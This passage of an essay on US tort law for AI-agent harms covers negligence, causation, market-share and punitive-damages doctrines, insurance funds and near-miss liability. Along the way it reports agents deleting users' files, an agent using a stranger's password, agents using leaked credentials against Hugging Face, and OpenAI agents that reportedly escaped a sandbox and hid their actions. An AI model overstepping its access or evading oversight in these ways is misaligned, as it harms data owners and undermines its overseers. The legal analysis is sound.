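Suppose it would cost the firm $250 a year in staff time to approve every large deletion. Without approvals, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying someone's data, with a typical loss of $80,000. The expected loss is $800 a year, which is more than the approvals would cost, so the firm was careless to skip them. For the developer, the claimant would have to identify a different precaution, such as training the model not to use passwords that nobody gave it, and show that this precaution was practical at the time.

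**Was the deletion foreseeable?** Courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Agents have deleted the wrong files often enough to make this part of her case easy:

- In April 2026 one wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.
- In September another deleted about 48,000 files after a user had told it to change only a test copy, Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.
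- In November an agent that was renumbering pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

The agents in these incidents deleted their own users' data, so the firm might argue that it could not have expected an agent to break into a stranger's account. That would be harder to argue after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents used leaked credentials. The firm's internal records could weaken the argument further. For example, CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before the breach.

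**What caused it?** The storage company's access records would probably trace the deletion to the firm, and the agent's log would show each step. The contractor's mistake, the firm's permissions and the model's tendency to use the password can all be but-for causes, because the deletion would not have happened without any one of them. An expert could rerun the logged episode to test how much the firm's instructions mattered.

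A jury might assign 60 per cent of the fault to the firm, 25 per cent to the developer and 15 per cent to the contractor. Under California law, defendants who share the blame are jointly liable for economic losses, so if the firm and the contractor are bankrupt, the photographer can collect the full $80,000 from the developer.

Her loss depends on whether she had a backup. If she did, she lost a few hours. Cross reports that the professor, William Baude, recovered his files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. If she didn't, she could estimate the value of the pictures from past licence fees, but the defendants would say that she should have kept a copy.

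They might also argue that deleted data is pure economic loss, which negligence law usually doesn't compensate. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to businesses that lost income after a leak but suffered no property damage. The photographer has a good answer, because the agent destroyed files she owned. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court treated electronic records as property that can be wrongfully taken. The EU's Product Liability Directive would not help her, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

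A court could decide this case today. Some of the legal questions are unsettled, but judges regularly settle questions like these, and the log contains most of the facts.

### If the log is missing

The photographer's case is harder if the firm deleted its log before she complained. Courts have several doctrines for plaintiffs who can't show exactly what went wrong or who did it, but each would apply to her case only in some circumstances.

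**Res ipsa loquitur**, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer carelessness from the fact that an accident happened. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say why it fell, but barrels don't usually fall out of windows if people handle them carefully. A plaintiff must also show that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident and that she didn't cause it.

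If the storage company's records show that the firm's agent logged in to her account, she has a good argument against the firm. In California, the firm would then have to produce evidence that it took care. She has a much weaker argument against the developer, which did not control the agent's permissions. A model can also make a bad mistake even if its developer took every reasonable precaution, so the mistake alone is poor evidence that the developer was careless.

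**Alternative liability** comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired in the plaintiff's direction, and a pellet from one of their guns hit his eye. He couldn't prove which hunter had fired it. The California Supreme Court ruled that each hunter had to prove he had not fired the pellet, and that both were liable if neither could.

This would help the photographer if two firms' agents had the same password, both were carelessly deleting files that night, and the records didn't show which one entered her account. It would not help if one firm had taken proper care, or if a dozen other firms she can't identify also had the password. It also doesn't help her choose between the design firm and the developer, because both contributed to the same deletion.

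**Market-share liability** comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages, and some of the daughters born from those pregnancies developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and most daughters couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each company paying according to its share.

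Suppose the design firm switches between two developers' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and can't say which one was running. Sales figures would be a poor guide, because DES had the same formula whoever made it, while AI models differ in how often they make mistakes. A fairer method would multiply each developer's market share by its model's error rate:

| Developer | Share of use | Wrongful deletions per million tasks | Share of the damages |
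|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 20% |
| B | 40% | 6 | 80% |

The last column comes from 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for B. The calculation needs reliable error rates, which developers may not have measured. Even with good figures, the method is fair only over many cases. If 1,000 photographers sue, each developer pays for roughly the harm its model did, but if only one sues, one of the developers pays for harm its model didn't cause.

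**Strict liability**, which needs no proof of carelessness, might apply if a court treated the model as a product, as the Raines want a court to treat ChatGPT. American courts also impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. These activities are uncommon and carry a serious risk of physical harm even when people take care. Deleting old files doesn't meet that test. Testing hundreds of agents' hacking skills with safeguards off comes closer, although the harm so far has been to data. Even under strict liability, the photographer would still have to prove who deleted her pictures, so it would be little help if she can't.

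**Employer's liability** would help her most against the firm. An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the firm had told an intern to clear out old files and the intern had used a stranger's password, she would not have to show which instruction or permission the firm got wrong.

This rule depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and software can't be negligent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott suggested getting round this by comparing what the system did with what a reasonable person would have done. For example, an intern who entered a stranger's account and deleted everything in it would plainly be at fault.

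A small Canadian case suggests that judges may be willing to hold firms liable for what their AI agents do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. A similar rule for agents would be reasonable, because the firm decides what to delegate, gets the benefit and can insure against mistakes. The rule would not make the developer liable, because the developer didn't give the agent its task.

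### Paying for near misses

Some of these doctrines may also apply when an agent does far more damage. In a RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that AI developers already have a duty to take reasonable care, even without a special law. They expect companies that fall behind the industry's best safety practices to face more liability. They are less sure what courts will do when someone else misuses a model, because the answer may vary widely by state.

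Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks ordinary damages are too small to deter the worst risks. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the developer might be bankrupt or there might be no functioning court. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes charging developers earlier, through punitive damages in cases where a smaller accident reveals that the company had risked a much larger one. In simplified form, the award would be:

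punitive damages = (probability of catastrophe × its cost) ÷ probability of a smaller accident that leads to an award

Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $1 million. It also carries a 1 per cent chance of a smaller accident that ends in a judgment against the developer. If that judgment included $100 million in punitive damages, the developer's expected punitive damages would be 1 per cent of that, or $1 million, so it would face the disaster's full expected cost before releasing the model.

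Weil would reserve the largest awards for accidents that a developer could have prevented with the same measures that reduce the risk of catastrophe. An accident in which an agent deletes the wrong folder because of a typing error would not qualify, but one in which agents escape a test environment and try to hide their actions, as OpenAI's reportedly did, is a much better candidate.

American law would have to change a good deal first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident cost its victim $500,000, nine times that is $4.5 million, far less than $100 million. The Court did allow $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss in *TXO v. Alliance*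 (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its target much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone a catastrophe threatens would be outside it. A fine payable to the state might avoid some of these limits.

The estimate of the probability would be very hard to defend. If an expert changed it from one in a million to one in 10,000, the award would rise from $100 million to $10 billion. Nobody can measure an error rate for predictions of an event that has never happened, so a court could exclude the testimony under Rule 702. Plaintiffs might quote the companies' own executives. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits against five AI companies, cites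 the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly. But that estimate concerns the future of AI, not the release of one company's model.

Weil's proposal also works only if a victim is willing to sue, and so far Hugging Face is not. Even a willing victim can settle privately before a jury considers the wider risk.

### When damages come too late

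Weil's idea partly addresses the problem of insolvency. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from causing $1 trillion of harm than from causing $50 billion, so liability for the remaining $950 billion does not deter it. Charging for near misses makes the company pay while it still has the money. Insurance could cover some of the gap, and Weil would require developers to carry it. But Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

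There would also be nobody to bring a claim if everyone died. Survivors of an engineered virus that killed millions might never learn which model had helped to design it.

Harm from many interacting agents can be hard to trace even if everyone survives and every log exists. The roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack belonged to one company, so a court doesn't need to decide which of them did what. It would need to if the agents belonged to hundreds of firms. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down sharply before they recovered, all within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation, which centred on one fund's large automated sale and other programs' reactions to it. In 2015 prosecutors charged a British trader, alleging that he had also contributed. If 500 agents caused a crash by each reacting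 sensibly to the others, an investigator might find the cause without finding anyone who had been careless.

Courts can issue injunctions to prevent harm, and the plaintiffs in several of these cases want them. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A state can make such a request more easily than a private plaintiff who can show only a risk of future harm. But the judge would have to decide how dangerous an unreleased model is, mostly from the developer's own evidence. The judge would also have to update the order as new models appear, and judges don't have the staff to do either task well.

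### Asbestos, tobacco and DES

Courts have handled large harms with uncertain causes before. Workers who had breathed asbestos dust from several companies' products could rarely prove whose fibres had caused their cancer. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's Supreme Court allowed them to show instead that a company's product had contributed substantially to their risk. Judges might reason similarly when several AI agents each made an accident more likely.

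Johns-Manville, a leading asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, but it later funded a trust that paid victims. The trust ran short of money and cut its payments to a small fraction of each claim's value. An earlier RAND report, *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, at a cost of $70 billion to companies and insurers. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs.

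Smokers lost nearly all their lawsuits for four decades, partly because juries blamed them for smoking. In the 1990s, states sued the tobacco companies, mainly to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, and didn't have to defend any one smoker's choices. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Bonta has a similar advantage in his suit against OpenAI, because he can rely on a danger to the public without proving that a particular person was injured.

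This history is good evidence that courts can cope with large numbers of victims or defendants, but it does little to answer the complaint about delay. Doctors stopped prescribing DES to pregnant women in 1971, and *Sindell* was decided nine years later. Asbestos and tobacco companies sold their products for decades after researchers had linked them to disease. These products also harmed people slowly and left many survivors to sue. Some of the diseases were distinctive. Mesothelioma is rare without exposure to asbestos, while a deleted file or a failed power grid could have many causes.

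### Which harms courts can decide

The table sorts some possible harms by what a court would need in order to decide a claim for damages.

| Harm | Could a court decide the claim? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's agent deletes a stranger's data, and the log survives | Yes, now | The owner is known, the loss is limited and ordinary negligence law applies. |
| A developer's agents break into another company | Yes, now | One company owns all the agents, and the victim can sue. |
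| An anonymous agent defames someone | With better records | The victim needs a reliable way to find the operator. |
| An agent causes a loss, and its log is gone | With better records or a presumption | Nobody can tell the firm's mistake from the developer's. |
| Hundreds of firms' agents together crash a market | Mostly regulation or insurance | Each firm may have acted reasonably. |
| A model helps someone to release a deadly virus | Regulation and insurance | Victims may not trace the model, and damages would exceed any company's assets. |
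| AI systems permanently escape human control | Regulation | Compensation afterwards may be impossible. |

Whether a case falls into the first or second group depends on choices that people can easily make before an accident. A platform could require each agent's account to name a responsible person, whose identity the platform would reveal only under a court order. Shambaugh has called for policies on operator liability and for a way to trace agents to their owners. If a company failed to keep a log it should have kept, a court could apply a presumption against it. Neither measure would help much with the market crash, because investigators may know every agent's owner and still find no fault.

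The nuclear industry offers a model for disasters that most people would survive but that one company could not pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The two layers now provide roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI could pay victims before anyone established which developer's agent did what, although the companies would argue about who should contribute most. Insurers might also demand safety tests before covering a model, but they have little past data for setting prices.

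No fund can compensate people for a permanent loss of control over AI, so rules for that risk have to prevent it. They could require secure test environments, outside inspections and prompt reports of near misses. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.
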